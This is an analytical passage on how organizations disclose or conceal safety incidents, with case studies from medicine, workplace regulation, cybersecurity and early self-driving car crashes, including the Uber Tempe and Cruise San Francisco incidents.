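An air traffic controller in the same study recalled the "30-day club" of the early 1990s. The law required authorities to keep radar and voice tapes for 30 days. After a serious incident, controllers said nothing until the tapes had been recycled, which lowered what the disclosure model calls the exposure probability, and then talked about the incident freely.

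### The Bawa-Garba and Vaught cases

Two criminal cases seemed likely to make health workers more secretive. The first began in February 2011, when six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee doctor treating him, had not recognized how ill he was. She had just returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter.

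A tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba in 2017, but the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, appealed for a harsher penalty. The High Court removed her from the medical register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

The case affected candour mostly because of what many doctors believed about the evidence. British trainee doctors have to write reflections on their mistakes, and many doctors believed that expert witnesses at the trial had drawn on Bawa-Garba's reflections, according to Pulse's *Half of doctors fear facing blame for errors due to system failings*. Her defence organization said that the jury never saw her electronic portfolio of reflections, but this did not convince everyone.

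The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, surveyed 8,000 doctors. Ninety-five percent feared making an error, more than half feared being blamed for system failures, and only a quarter were happy to record reflections. The union's chair, Chaand Nagpaul, told Pulse that the GMC's appeal would make doctors less open and so undermine patient safety.

Some of the fear lasted. *'I feel many of my reflections are forced'* reports that trainee family doctors who had qualified abroad still mentioned the case several years later. One wrote that "certain reflections should be edited". The trainees mentioned fear of repercussions less often than other complaints about reflection, but those who raised it felt strongly.

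There is much less evidence on what doctors reported. *How often do doctors report serious clinical incidents?* notes that nobody had previously published data on real reporting patterns among British health workers. It used records from two NHS hospitals for 2011 to 2019, but its aim was to compare doctors with other staff, not to test whether the case changed anything. The national total of incident reports in England kept rising in 2018 and 2019, but nurses file most of those reports, so the total can't show whether doctors had begun to leave things out. It is therefore reasonably clear that the case made doctors warier about written reflections, but not that it reduced incident reporting.

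The American case began on December 26, 2017, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, meant to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, the sedative Versed. When she could not find it in the electronic drug cabinet, she overrode a safeguard and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. Vanderbilt fired her and reached a confidential settlement with the family. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018.

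Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation, and nobody prosecuted the hospital. The verdict is hard to reconcile with just culture, because Vaught had reported her own error and the jury had not found her guilty of killing recklessly.

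The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting errors would discourage nurses from reporting them. This is plausible, but no one seems to have published counts of error reports from before and after the conviction that would test it. In 2024 Kentucky's legislature acted on the same worry by shielding health workers from criminal liability for errors, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

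### Why better-led teams reported more errors

Report counts are as hard to interpret in hospitals as in aviation. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations learn, discovered this unexpectedly in research published in 1996, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes. She had expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors.

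The research covered eight units in two hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 actual or potential injuries from drug errors per thousand patient days. 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists also answered a survey about their units. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

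The units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The independent ranking of openness also closely followed the error rates, with one unit out of place. The manager of the most open unit thought it vital not to punish mistakes. On the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient recalled that the manager had treated her as if she were "on trial".

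Well-led units could conceivably have made more mistakes. Edmondson checked this by separating the errors by how investigators had learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that the charts also revealed. We would expect this pattern if well-led units differed mainly in their staff's willingness to speak up. But with only eight units, the difference between the correlations is suggestive at best, and Edmondson accepted that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed.

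Report counts can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose one ward makes 10 errors and reports 8, while another makes 20 and reports 4. The safer ward has twice as many reports. Rewarding the ward with fewer reports will punish the safer ward and teach both to report less.

Edmondson also found large differences between units in the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), she attributed them to small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, and to particular doctors and nurse managers. An organization that adopts a just culture policy may therefore still have teams in which nobody dares to report errors.

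### Michigan's experiment with admitting fault

Hospitals have traditionally worried that admitting an error to a patient invites a lawsuit. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. When it found no error, it explained why and defended itself vigorously. By February 2003 it had linked the programme to its wider safety work, so that investigations of claims also led to improvements in care.

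Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared claims from before the programme started with claims from after it was fully in place. The study covered 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly | 2.13 | 0.75 |
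| Median years to resolve a claim | 1.36 | 0.95 |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer lawsuits. The rate of other claims also fell, but chance could easily explain that drop. Total liability costs fell by 59 percent relative to the hospital's revenue.

The results do not prove that honesty saves money, because the study had no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The state's 1994 limits on such lawsuits may also have had delayed effects. Kachalia and colleagues tried to allow for such trends by using the hospital's own forecasts, and found that costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 percent lower than forecast. This is some evidence that the programme helped, though it depends on the quality of the forecasts.

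Michigan also had unusual advantages. The university employed almost all its doctors and owned the company that insured them. The university usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Doctors elsewhere might resist a settlement that put their names there. Michigan also offered money when it admitted fault, so the study can't show what happens when a hospital admits fault and offers no money.

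Patients may have benefited less than the hospital did. The share of claims that ended in compensation fell from 50.5 to 42.8 percent. Perhaps an honest explanation satisfied some patients, or safer care left fewer with a valid claim, but the hospital may also have missed or failed to disclose some errors.

The number of incidents that staff reported to the hospital's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008, presumably because staff were reporting a larger share of them and not because care had become more dangerous. The programme does not explain the whole increase, because reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before it began. The safest conclusion is that a large hospital can admit its errors and compensate patients without being overwhelmed by lawsuits. The cost of disclosure, D, may therefore be lower for a company than its lawyers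 expect.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that public exposure makes organizations safer comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts can inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA adopted a common policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

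An April 2009 press release shows the kind of publicity employers had to fear. In it, OSHA announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but is far more likely to appear in the news. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near employers fined just above and just below the threshold. OSHA had told only its own staff about the threshold, so employers and critics of the inspectors were less likely to have bargained over which side of it a penalty fell.

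A press release about a workplace's penalty led to 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, with smaller effects out to about 50 kilometres. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent, so reading about a neighbour's penalty apparently had more effect than being inspected. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

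The figure of 210 is less certain than the fall in violations, because it also depends on how many neighbouring workplaces improved and on how effective an inspection is. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a deliberately conservative estimate that one press release had the effect of at least 40 inspections.

In the draft, Johnson also found that inspections following a death or another very serious accident became less frequent near publicized employers. Such accidents are harder to hide than a missing guardrail, so it is unlikely that employers only became better at hiding problems from inspectors.

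Publicity made workplaces safer only where someone could use it to press for change. Workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions, even if their own staff were not members, but showed no improvement where unions were weak. Johnson attributes this to workers with bargaining power, who can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks, for example, dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized the manufacturer's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

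OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, so an employer could avoid a press release only by complying, not by keeping quiet. Shaming may not help safety learning if a regulator instead learns of most incidents from the companies responsible, because publicizing the incidents then makes disclosure more damaging to those companies without making concealment any riskier.

The policy also depends on who is in power. When Donald Trump first became president in January 2017, OSHA stopped issuing press releases for about a month. It resumed with one praising a safety partnership with a construction trade group, as ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reported. But OSHA was publicizing proposed fines again by August 2026, during Trump's second term, when its *News Releases* (2026) included one about $496,000 in proposed fines against a Pennsylvania brick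 manufacturer for exposing workers to silica.

### How much to reduce the penalty for a confession

Someone who confesses to a violation could receive a lower penalty instead of full immunity. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much lower it should be. Let s be the penalty for someone the authorities catch, and p the probability of catching them. A person who stays silent expects to pay p × s on average. If the penalty for confessing, r, equals that amount or is very slightly less, people who care only about the average cost will confess:

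r = p × s.

If the full penalty s is 100 and the chance p of getting caught is 30 percent, the penalty after confessing, r, is 30. The discount for confessing is s − r, or s × (1 − p), which is 70 here. If p were only 10 percent, the discount would have to rise to 90. Someone who confesses before the police have any evidence should therefore get a much larger discount than someone who confesses when an arrest is close.

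The discount does not encourage violations, because a violator expects to pay 30 either way, but it saves the authorities the cost of investigating everyone who confesses. People who dislike risk also benefit, since they exchange a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a certain, moderate one. The case for such a scheme is stronger when investigators sometimes clear guilty people by mistake. They must then investigate more often to keep up the same deterrence, so each confession saves more work.

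Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why some people still stay silent. The discount may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not realize they have broken a rule, and some may know that they in particular are unlikely to get caught. Kaplow and Shavell thought the first reason was common, because discounts were often modest even where detection was far from certain.

A company that confesses to an incident faces other costs besides the penalty. With the disclosure model's starting values, hiding an incident costs the company 30 on average. If bad press and lawsuits after a confession would cost 25, the company will confess only if the fine is below 5. If they would cost 40, it will hide the incident even if the regulator waives the fine entirely. To get a confession, the regulator must then make exposure more likely, raise the penalty for concealment, or protect the company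 from some of the other costs, for instance by keeping its report confidential.

Like the disclosure model, the theory leaves out what others can learn from a confession. When those lessons are valuable, a discount larger than s × (1 − p) may be worthwhile even though it weakens deterrence a little. American aviation makes this trade-off for inadvertent violations, where there is less to deter.

### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

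In computer security, the case of Joe Sullivan is a clear example of punishment for concealment. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, was chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber. In November 2016 he testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a 2014 breach. Ten days later, hackers told Uber that they had broken in. They had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers.

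Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected about the breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber's new chief executive disclosed the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He was convicted for hiding the breach from investigators, not for failing to prevent it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors pointed out that the concealment also harmed others, because the same hackers went on to attack Lynda.com, an online education company.

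The conviction gave security chiefs a personal reason to disclose breaches, even when their employers would prefer silence. But many of them thought it was unfair, partly because Uber's chief executive at the time had known of the payment and was not charged. Some predicted that good people would avoid the job or put less in writing. As with the Vaught case, there is no good measure of whether this happened.

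### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board's telecom inquiry

The United States also tried to create an equivalent of the NTSB for computer security. President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the next year under the Department of Homeland Security. Its members were government officials and private security experts. They could not punish anyone or compel companies to give evidence.

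The board's most consequential inquiry concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. That September, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how they had obtained the key. It later found that it had no evidence for this explanation, but corrected the public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In its report the following month, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Without an independent investigator, other companies might have kept drawing lessons from a mistaken explanation.

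When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, in which hackers had broken into several American telephone companies. The Department of Homeland Security promptly dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, saying it wanted to end the misuse of resources. This halted the inquiry, but because the order applied to every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to protect the telephone companies from scrutiny. The NTSB is more secure because Congress established it by law, whereas the board existed only by presidential order.

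### Which conduct each regime punished

Only the self-reporting theory deliberately punishes both the error and its concealment, and makes concealment more expensive.

| Regime | Was the error punished? | Was concealment punished? |
|---|---|---|
| Bawa-Garba prosecution | Yes | Not at issue |
| Vaught prosecution | Yes, although she reported it | No, the hospital escaped prosecution |
| Michigan programme | The hospital paid compensation, usually without naming individuals | No separate penalty |
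| OSHA press releases | Yes, with fines and publicity | Not by the press releases |
| Kaplow and Shavell's proposal | Yes, at a discount for those who confess | Yes, with the full penalty if caught |
| Sullivan prosecution | No | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No, though its reports could embarrass a company | No |

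## The first self-driving deaths, 2016 to 2019

In each of the best-known early deaths involving automated driving, the person at the wheel was not watching the road. This made it easy to blame the driver and overlook why the driver had stopped watching and why the car had not braked by itself.

### Tesla's dispute with investigators

Joshua Brown died on May 7, 2016, when his Tesla hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch for hazards. According to the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, this was the first fatal American crash of a vehicle in such a mode. The public heard about it only on June 30, when Tesla announced that federal regulators had opened an inquiry.

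Autopilot checked whether drivers were attentive by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel. On Brown's last trip it ran for 37 minutes and sensed his hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB, which looked at more than defects, found that the truck driver had failed to give way, that Brown had relied too heavily on Autopilot, and that Tesla's design had let him do so. It asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. By early 2020, only Tesla had not replied.

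On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla left its lane on Autopilot and hit a highway barrier. The NTSB made Tesla a party to the investigation, so the company's engineers could help with the technical work. In return, Tesla agreed not to release or analyse evidence in public without consulting the board.

*Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) describes how this arrangement broke down. On March 27 Tesla said it did not plan to share more details until the investigation was over. Three days later it announced that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. The statement was accurate, but it left out two facts that the NTSB published in its preliminary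 report that June. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and the car had sped up in its final three seconds.

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on April 6 to explain the rules again, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation. A few days later, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang for the crash and pointing out that he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot. An engineer might take the same fact as a sign that Autopilot had a recurring fault there.

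Sumwalt removed Tesla from the investigation on April 11. In the letter confirming this, the NTSB (2018) objected that Tesla had published incomplete information and speculated about the cause without consulting the agency. Tesla therefore broke the rules by announcing a conclusion early, and a statement blaming the barrier would have broken them too.

Tesla replied that it had already withdrawn and that the board cared more about headlines than safety. It also claimed that people driving a Tesla with Autopilot hardware were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. That figure can't show that Autopilot prevented any deaths, because it compared Teslas with all American vehicles, whatever their age or type, and counted Teslas whether or not Autopilot was on.

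The NTSB published its findings in February 2020. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, the board found that a phone game had probably distracted Huang, that he had relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's driver monitoring was ineffective. It also found that Huang would probably have survived if California had repaired a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier. Tesla was right that Huang was not paying attention, but its account left out the causes that Tesla and the state could have fixed.

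### Elaine Herzberg's death and the case against the driver

Five days before Huang's crash, a self-driving Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

In 2015 Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, issued an order that let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. When California stopped Uber's tests in December 2016 because the company had no permit, Ducey invited Uber to Arizona. Another order, 17 days before Herzberg died, added some conditions for cars with nobody inside but almost none for cars with a safety driver.

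The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Moir had watched the car's video and thought the collision would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The police then released two clips, one showing a very dark road and the other showing Vasquez looking down and then up in horror. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how television and websites replayed the clips and coverage soon focused on Vasquez as the cause.

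The video made the road look darker than it was. On March 22 the police returned at the same hour and drove the Uber car slowly toward an officer holding a bicycle, whom the officer driving could see from 637 feet away. The officer driving knew where to look, but NTSB investigators who attended also judged that the streetlights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough. The video also damaged Uber. Ducey called it disturbing when he suspended the company's tests on March 26.

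Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company, and gave little explanation. The case went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

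Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Because of the settlement and Vasquez's plea, no jury weighed the evidence about the company. The plea also left unresolved her lawyers' claim that she had only been listening to a television programme while checking a work phone.

### What the NTSB found in Tempe

Much of what we know about Uber's part therefore comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time it changed the label, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was going. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk,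 although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not to soften the impact.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off during tests because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed in its simulations that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, reached a similar conclusion on a closed track with a dummy.

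Phone records showed that Vasquez had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and video showed her looking down for about a third of the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The agency named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

The board also listed contributing factors. It blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and the lack of measures against *automation complacency*, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board did not list NHTSA as a contributing factor, but elsewhere it called the agency's system of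 voluntary safety reports inadequate.

Uber had reason to know that operators used their phones. Its managers seldom reviewed footage from the cameras that faced operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. In the autumn of 2017 it nevertheless cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the person most likely to notice an operator looking at a phone.

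### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, argues that people in Vasquez's position can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, a person who had limited control over a system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish (2016) posted an early version of the argument almost two years before Herzberg died, so the idea was not an attempt to explain this case.

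One of Elish's main examples is Three Mile Island, where early headlines blamed the operators even though their instruments had misled them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who became confused and stalled the aircraft. American news coverage stressed the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

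Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and not the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident. Tempe fits this well, since within a day the police chief raised the possibility of charging Vasquez.

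Tempe fits the rest of the definition less well. Vasquez had more than limited control, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. A just culture would not have protected her either, since she knew that Uber prohibited phones. But Uber's share of the blame is a separate question. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and decades of research had shown that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Uber could have expected some operators to lose concentration and made sure that a lapse was not fatal. Convicting one operator may persuade others to put their phones away, but it gives a company little reason to hire a second operator or restore automatic emergency braking.

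### How partisan the disputes were

Democrats as well as Republicans had allowed self-driving tests with little regulation before the Tempe crash. Ducey and the prosecutors were Republicans, but Pittsburgh's Democratic mayor, Bill Peduto, had also welcomed Uber, and Pennsylvania, under a Democratic governor, had no guidance for such tests. NHTSA's guidelines were voluntary under both President Barack Obama and President Trump, although the Obama version said that safety reports might later become mandatory.

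Congress divided somewhat more by party. In 2017 the House passed by voice vote a bill to make it easier to deploy self-driving cars, but the Senate's version stalled in 2018, largely because several Democrats wanted stronger safety rules.

The NTSB's members came from both parties and adopted the Tempe report together. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, a Trump appointee, wrote in a separate statement that the Trump administration's NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second". The main division seems to have been between officials who wanted to attract or encourage the industry and those whose job was to investigate its failures. This fits the 2021 survey of state legislators, in which the parties barely differed on self-driving cars.

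### What changed, and what remains open

Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. In December it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and changed its software to account for people crossing anywhere. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for a halt to testing. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

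Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Companies testing above 25 mph needed either a second operator or extra training for a single one. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state joined. Arizona had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB's report in November 2019, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

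The following table combines the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* with decisions the board made in March 2026.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finish building a safety management system | Uber's self-driving division | Closed in 2024 |
| Urge all states to review companies' testing plans | The association of state motor vehicle agencies | Closed in 2020 |
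| Require safety reports from companies that test, and evaluate them | NHTSA | No closing date listed |
| Review testing plans before granting permits | Arizona | No closing date listed |
| Define and require crash data on automated driving (after Brown's death) | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Closed as unacceptable, and replaced |
| Set and enforce standards for driver monitoring (after Huang's death) | NHTSA | Closed as acceptable, and replaced |
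| Evaluate Autopilot for defects (after Huang's death) | NHTSA | Open, with an acceptable response |

The board sometimes closes recommendations that have not been carried out. It closed its recommendation to Uber more than three years after Uber had sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer. It also closed its earlier request for national standards on driver monitoring in the same report that called the need for them urgent. The Autopilot recommendation has had more effect. After a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers.

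The least progress has been on crash data. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but no federal rule requires cars to record whether their partial automation was on. Almost ten years after Brown died, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA for such a rule in letters about two fatal Ford crashes. Without Ford's help, neither the NTSB nor the local police could have established that the cars' partial automation was on.

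## Robotaxi crashes and local politics, 2021 to 2026

A robotaxi has no driver to blame, so when one crashes, people argue about the company that runs it and the officials who let it operate. Since 2021, companies have had to report these crashes to NHTSA.

### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021, NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies, from carmakers to software firms. They had 24 hours to report a crash, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers both self-driving cars and partial automation such as Tesla's Autopilot.

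Companies can't easily leave crashes out of their reports, because the order defines reportable crashes broadly. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The duty to report begins when the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. It applies whether or not the company has checked the facts, so a company gains little by choosing not to investigate.

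The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report lesser crashes of self-driving cars monthly, but can leave out those in which another vehicle hit their car and did no more than $1,000 of damage. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day.

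NHTSA publishes the reports after removing personal information. Companies may also ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) lists the same exceptions for an earlier version of the requirements. Losing the narrative is the most serious, because that is where a company would explain that its car did something the form has no box for, such as driving on after it had stopped.

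Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of Donald Trump's transition teams wanted to scrap the order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). The new administration kept it but replaced the one-day deadline with the five-day one, added the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring scheduled updates from companies with nothing new to add. Consumer Reports objected that the changes did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

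When NHTSA asked for public comments on renewing the order in 2026, people proposed that it also collect near misses and mileage and verify the reports. NHTSA declined all three proposals in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It argued that near-miss reports would add to companies' paperwork, that the order was meant to give early warning of defects and not to compare companies, and that verification would delay the reports. As a result, a robotaxi that drives into a construction zone and hits nothing does not appear in the data, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles that year, according to Crowell's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

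### San Francisco's fight with the robotaxis

Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), began charging for driverless rides there in June 2022. The city had little say, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the CPUC voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides across the city at any hour, over the objections of the city's fire and transport departments. A week later a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

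*In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup...* (Mathews, 2024) describes how bitter the dispute became. City officials complained that Cruise's cars broke down in traffic and blocked public transport. Some residents put traffic cones on the cars to make them pull over, others slashed their tyres, and one man repeatedly chased them with a hatchet. Some of the criticism was wrong. On a podcast, Jeff Tumlin, head of the city's transport agency, made inaccurate statements about the data that robotaxi companies shared, and the podcast had to publish a correction.

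But some of Cruise's staff had similar worries. One former employee told Mathews that the cars sometimes froze in the middle of junctions and could not detect objects close to the ground. Another said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before launching the service, and that in 2022 it reduced or stopped the fleet over even small problems. In 2023 the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, focused on expanding quickly. One person who worked there said Cruise aimed for $150 million in annual revenue by the end of the year.

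### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a downtown San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began to brake only about a quarter of a second before it hit her.

The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging the woman underneath. Cruise later explained in a blog post that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over rather than stay put. The software also failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car could have gone as far as 100 feet looking for a place to pull over, but it stopped sooner because it detected something interfering with a tyre. The woman survived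 with serious injuries.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials and reporters after the crash. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission the following January (Cruise, 2024).

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had left it out. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Shortly before midnight David Estrada, who ran government affairs, complained to a colleague, Prashanthi Raman, that Cruise was afraid to release an "exonerating video". She answered that they were "under siege". Neither seems to have known yet that the Cruise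 car had dragged the woman.

Cruise published a statement about the Nissan at 12:53 a.m. Its communications staff also drafted a line for reporters, which claimed that the Cruise car had come to a "complete stop" immediately after hitting the woman.

Evidence against that line already existed. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and the photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's system alerted no one until the rest of the car's data had uploaded, more than four hours later.

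At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineer and director of systems integrity, worked out from other data that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. When one of them asked whether the woman had been under the car as it moved, he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed.

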